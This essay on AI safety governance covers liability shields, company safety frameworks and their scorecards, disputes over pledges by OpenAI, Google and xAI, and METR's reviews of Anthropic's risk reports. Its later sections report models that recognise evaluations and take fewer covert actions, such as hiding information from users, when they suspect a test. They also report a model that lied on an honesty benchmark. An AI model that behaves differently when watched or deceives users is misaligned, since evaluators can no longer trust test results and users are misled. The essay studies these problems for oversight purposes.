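Without a liability shield, the developer would do the safety work because it saves $2 million overall. With both bodies available, it would choose the lenient one and skip the work, which would double the risk of disaster compared with ordinary liability. If only the strict body existed, the developer would still do the work and would save another $8 million, so the bargain would succeed on Ball's terms.

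The simplest fix is to stop developers from choosing their auditor. If the commission assigned auditors at random, a developer that drew the strict one would still join, because joining would cost $10 million, less than the $18 million cost of staying out. A developer that drew the lenient one would still be certified easily, so the commission would also need to check the auditors' work. For example, commission staff could open ordinary accounts and send a certified model dangerous requests to see whether the developer's monitoring caught them, much like the unannounced re-checks in Gujarat.

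Access rules that require a verification body to test the model and examine records of misuse would make a superficial certificate harder to issue, because the body could not rely on the developer's presentation. If it found that the monitoring didn't work, it would have to either demand repairs or leave evidence that it had ignored the problem.

Revocation would deter the developer only if it let victims sue over the disaster that exposed the lenient body. If it only ended protection for future injuries, the developer could get a new certificate and still owe nothing for the disaster. If victims could sue over that disaster, the lenient route would cost $2 million plus whatever part of the $20 million in expected damages the developer would again have to pay. It would cost more than the strict route if the developer expected to lose its liability protection after more than 40% of disasters.

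Excluding reckless and deceitful companies is only a partial safeguard, because it would not exclude the developer in the example, which bought a poor audit but did not lie or knowingly ignore a danger. A company that found a flaw and hid it would violate Ohio's requirement to disclose newly identified risks, but a company can avoid having anything to disclose by testing less. The law would need to require companies to look for risks as well as disclose the ones they find.

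Removing the shield for incidents that cause more than $500 million of damage, an alternative Ball mentions, would work better here. The lenient certificate would then cost the developer $22 million, including expected damages, and the strict one $20 million, so it would do the safety work without a certificate for $18 million. The bargain would not protect the developer from this particular risk, but it would no longer increase the risk. Ordinary liability is also limited, because a developer worth $5 billion cannot pay for a $50 billion disaster.

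Finally, even a strict certificate can become outdated. If researchers publish a new way around a model's safeguards in March and the next audit is in December, the developer could keep its liability protection for nine months without fixing the problem. Ohio's bill would let an IVO add a requirement as soon as it notified the attorney general, and withdraw verification from a developer that failed to comply. The attorney general would then have six months to reject the change. But an IVO could use the same procedure to weaken a requirement, and the weaker version would apply until the attorney general objected. A safer rule would let stricter requirements take effect immediately but require approval before weaker ones do.

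## Reputation as the reward for AI companies' safety frameworks

California's lawmakers removed the liability shield from their bill, but AI developers already gain an informal reward, a better reputation, for showing that they manage risk. Since 2023 the leading companies have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond if a model has them. A good framework may help a company recruit researchers, win over cautious customers and persuade legislators to let it write its own rules.

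Legislators have been partly persuaded. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that California and New York passed laws requiring developers to publish frameworks and follow them, but left most of the content to the companies. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks when companies change or breach their safety policies.

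### How a framework should stop a release

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete framework would contain. Under such a framework, the company identifies the risks, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons, and decides how much risk it will accept. It chooses measurable warning signs and names the safeguards each one requires. It also settles who makes the decisions and who checks them.

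A release decision should then follow an if-then rule. Suppose a developer plans to test whether its model helps novices complete the steps in making a dangerous virus. Before the test, it decides that if the model raises their success rate by more than 10 percentage points, its filters must block 99% of dangerous requests. If the model raises the rate by 15 points and the filters block only 95%, the developer must improve the filters before it releases the model, and if it can't, it should pause.

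The rule works only if the developer sets the numbers before it knows the results, and if the people who want to ship the product don't decide whether it passed. Most companies' frameworks fall short of both conditions. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who made the final decision. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

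### What the scorecards measure

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangers and protect them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company earned a point for each question on which it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%.

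A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. The ambiguity matters most for the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero on this measure, and the average score was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores it reports.) Some of these companies may have had good security but not disclosed it, since a detailed description could help a thief.

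High scores can mislead too. The average for watermarking and similar labels was 92%, but half the companies made no images or audio to label and mostly earned the points automatically. Meta's work with child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. AI is a young industry being held to standards that others took decades to develop, so low scores are unsurprising, but a company that copied the best available answer to every criterion would have scored 54%. The third-highest score, for the Emirati company G42, deserves some caution because SaferAI had helped write that framework.

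The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety incidents, military work and whistleblower protection as well as safety frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June.

| Company | White House commitments | Framework | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
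| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | n/a |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | n/a |
| xAI | n/a | 16% | F |

The three rankings are similar, but this is weak confirmation because all three rely mainly on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. Its grades also partly reflect cooperation and agreement with its own views, since a company gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. xAI fell from D to F in an edition for which it did not return the survey, the first time this had happened since the original edition, so the missing response may explain some of the fall.

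None of the scorecards can show whether the commitments changed anything. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may have been more interested in safety from the start, a selection effect like the one in OSHA's recognition scheme. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report what they did differently because of a commitment. This is the right question, but the answers would be self-reported.

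xAI shows how far a document's grade can be from a company's behaviour. Its framework scored above the median for identifying and analysing risks, and it included something rare, a numerical limit. According to Gallagher, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week after publishing this rule, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

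### OpenAI's compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about six people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Chief executive Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

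OpenAI's pledge was hard to check even though, unlike most safety commitments, it included a number. Only OpenAI knew how much computing power it had and who was using it, and the pledge included no yearly schedule. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied to the amount of computing power in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold in four years, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the later total.

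The White House scorecard could not reflect this failure well. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30. One of the five points it missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams, but that counted no more than the point for describing appropriate uses of its models.

### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

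The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of the updated Deep Think. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model since the update, and that the public used it for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

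The timing makes that plausible but does not prove it. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro makes the improvement look larger than it was, since Google had reported 45.1% for the previous version of Deep Think in November 2025. But a rise from 45% to 85% is still hard to call immaterial. If Google did run new evaluations, it may well have kept its promise, and the dispute is about whether outsiders could tell. Google could have settled that by publishing the results on the day of the release.

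OpenAI had a similar dispute that month over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having a "high" capability in cybersecurity. Critics read its framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. On that reading, the safeguards depend on an ability that OpenAI acknowledged it had no robust way to measure.

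### Frameworks that did change what companies built

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has produced at least one substantial safeguard. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. The policy required these measures because Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. The company might have built filters anyway, but the policy had specified the trigger and the response in advance.

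The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with contractors until April 2026, 11 months after the safeguard was introduced. Anthropic disclosed this itself in a risk report that August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, credited the company with revealing alarming things that it did not have to reveal.

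Companies have been less willing to keep promises that could stop a release. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic dropped its central pause commitment in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

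Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave a more interesting reason. The policy put the company under great pressure to conclude that its models lacked the capability in question, because crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous delay. Karnofsky does not believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but a refinery crew faces the same pressure when its bonus depends on reporting no injuries. A weaker promise may therefore lead a company to measure capabilities more honestly, though the results will also have less effect on what the company does.

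### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outsiders can learn much more when a company opens its records. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In the first half of 2026, METR (2026) examined the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, but judged the report's own evidence inadequate and expected Anthropic to revise the report.

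The next review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models rapidly improve their successors may have little time to notice a danger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this speedup. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

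In its public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that the speed-up had "not yet" reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

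METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic's public wording was arithmetically defensible but gave readers a misleading impression of how close the company was to the threshold.

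Both 1.97 and the 49% that a later xAI model scored on the honesty test fall just inside a limit the company had set for itself. Two numbers are far too few to establish bunching like that found in Gujarat's pollution audits, but a regulator could check for it with results from more models and companies.

METR also published its own estimate that day. Most of its team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed most of the increase to AI. Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed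 up. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the policy at Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

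METR's review may have influenced the announcement, but Anthropic had told investors, days before METR published, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The announcement also fits Karnofsky's argument, because a company can more easily admit to crossing a threshold once it has dropped its promise to pause.

Anthropic had considerable power over these reviews. In a separate review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. But when a company has a veto, readers can't know whether it has blocked a harsher review.

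The greater problem with using reputation as a reward is that these findings are public only because Anthropic gave METR access. If a company refuses access, reporters can't write about gaps between its private and public reports. Customers and recruits who respond to embarrassing headlines may therefore punish the more open company. A fairer scorecard would credit companies for granting access and count refusal against them, even when nothing else is known.

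### Safety scores that rise with capability

Even an honest company with open records needs a way to measure safety, and many of the available tests partly measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of dozens of models a single capability score, based on its results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared these scores with the models' results on safety tests. The more capable models also did better on many of the safety tests. TruthfulQA, for example, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a model can do better on it simply by knowing more facts.

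Suppose a developer does no new safety work but trains a larger model, and its score for truthfulness rises from 60% to 75%. Users benefit from the improvement, but the company would have made it anyway to sell a better product, so rewarding it achieves nothing. The developer may also present the higher score as evidence that the new model is safer overall, even though its greater capability could make it more dangerous if misused.

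Later researchers have tried to build tests without this flaw. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from knowledge by asking a model neutrally what it believes, then giving it a reason to lie and checking whether it contradicts itself. Larger models knew more but were not more honest, so a company can't satisfy this test just by building a more capable model. xAI used the test for its limit, then exempted a model that failed it.

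The experts behind the AI Safety Index see results from several safety benchmarks when they grade current harms. A scorecard could give less credit for general capability by comparing each model with others of similar capability. A model that scored 75% would then get little credit if similar models averaged 74%, and a lot if they averaged 60%.

### Models that recognise a test

A carmaker can reinforce only the side of the car that testers hit. Safety tests for AI have a further problem, because a model may be able to tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%,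 and people scored 92%.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, found that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained models not to act covertly, for instance by hiding information from users. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour, while unawareness increased it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory.

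A model can appear to get safer because it has become better at recognising tests. If it misbehaves in 1% of tasks it thinks are real and 0.2% of those it recognises as tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will fall as it recognises more tests, even if it behaves no better in real use.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 1% |
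| 50% | 0.60% | 1% |
| 80% | 0.36% | 1% |

Measured misbehaviour falls by 40% from the second row to the third, but nothing changes for users. A scheme that rewarded this drop would be rewarding the model's skill at recognising tests, even if everyone at the company was honest.

The problem now affects assessments of current risk. METR (2026) raised it as a weakness of the alignment tests behind Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or they can check samples of what models do in real use, much as Euro NCAP now tests driver-assistance systems on ordinary roads. Checking real use is more reliable, but it requires access to customers' conversations, which only the developer can grant.

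### What changes when a framework has legal force

Until recently, a company that broke its own framework risked only criticism. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also may not make materially false statements about its compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027.

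The fine is small compared with a large developer's revenue. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, and at that rate the company would take in $1 million in less than half an hour. The fine would not deter a developer that expected to gain tens of millions by releasing a model a week early. An official finding that the developer had broken its word could harm it more, because customers and recruits would have better evidence than an advocacy group's complaint.

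The attorney general would first have to prove a violation, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as one. xAI's limit of 50% would be fairly easy to enforce, apart from the argument over coding models, but a promise to "consider" further tests "as appropriate" would be almost impossible to break. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely, and puts those that had made the most specific promises at the greatest legal risk.

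Anthropic seems to have responded to this incentive. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's main policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. SaferAI's researchers, who had no stake in that argument, also found the main policy more comprehensive and graded it instead of the framework. Anthropic still calls the main policy voluntary. It revised the policy four times between February and July 2026 and posted marked-up copies showing the changes.

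Ball, who proposed the liability shield, has defended SB 53's lack of detailed requirements, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good ones. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write technical standards, but suggests leaving them to an independent body, like the one that sets American accounting rules, rather than to the companies. Audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, would help catch broken promises, but an auditor can only hold a company to what its framework contains. The EU's code of practice specifies some of what a framework should contain.

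A smaller change would be to require companies to file the same framework with the state that they show to customers and recruits. Some would probably weaken the public version to limit their legal risk, but they would have to do so openly. They could no longer earn a reputation from one document while being legally bound only by another.
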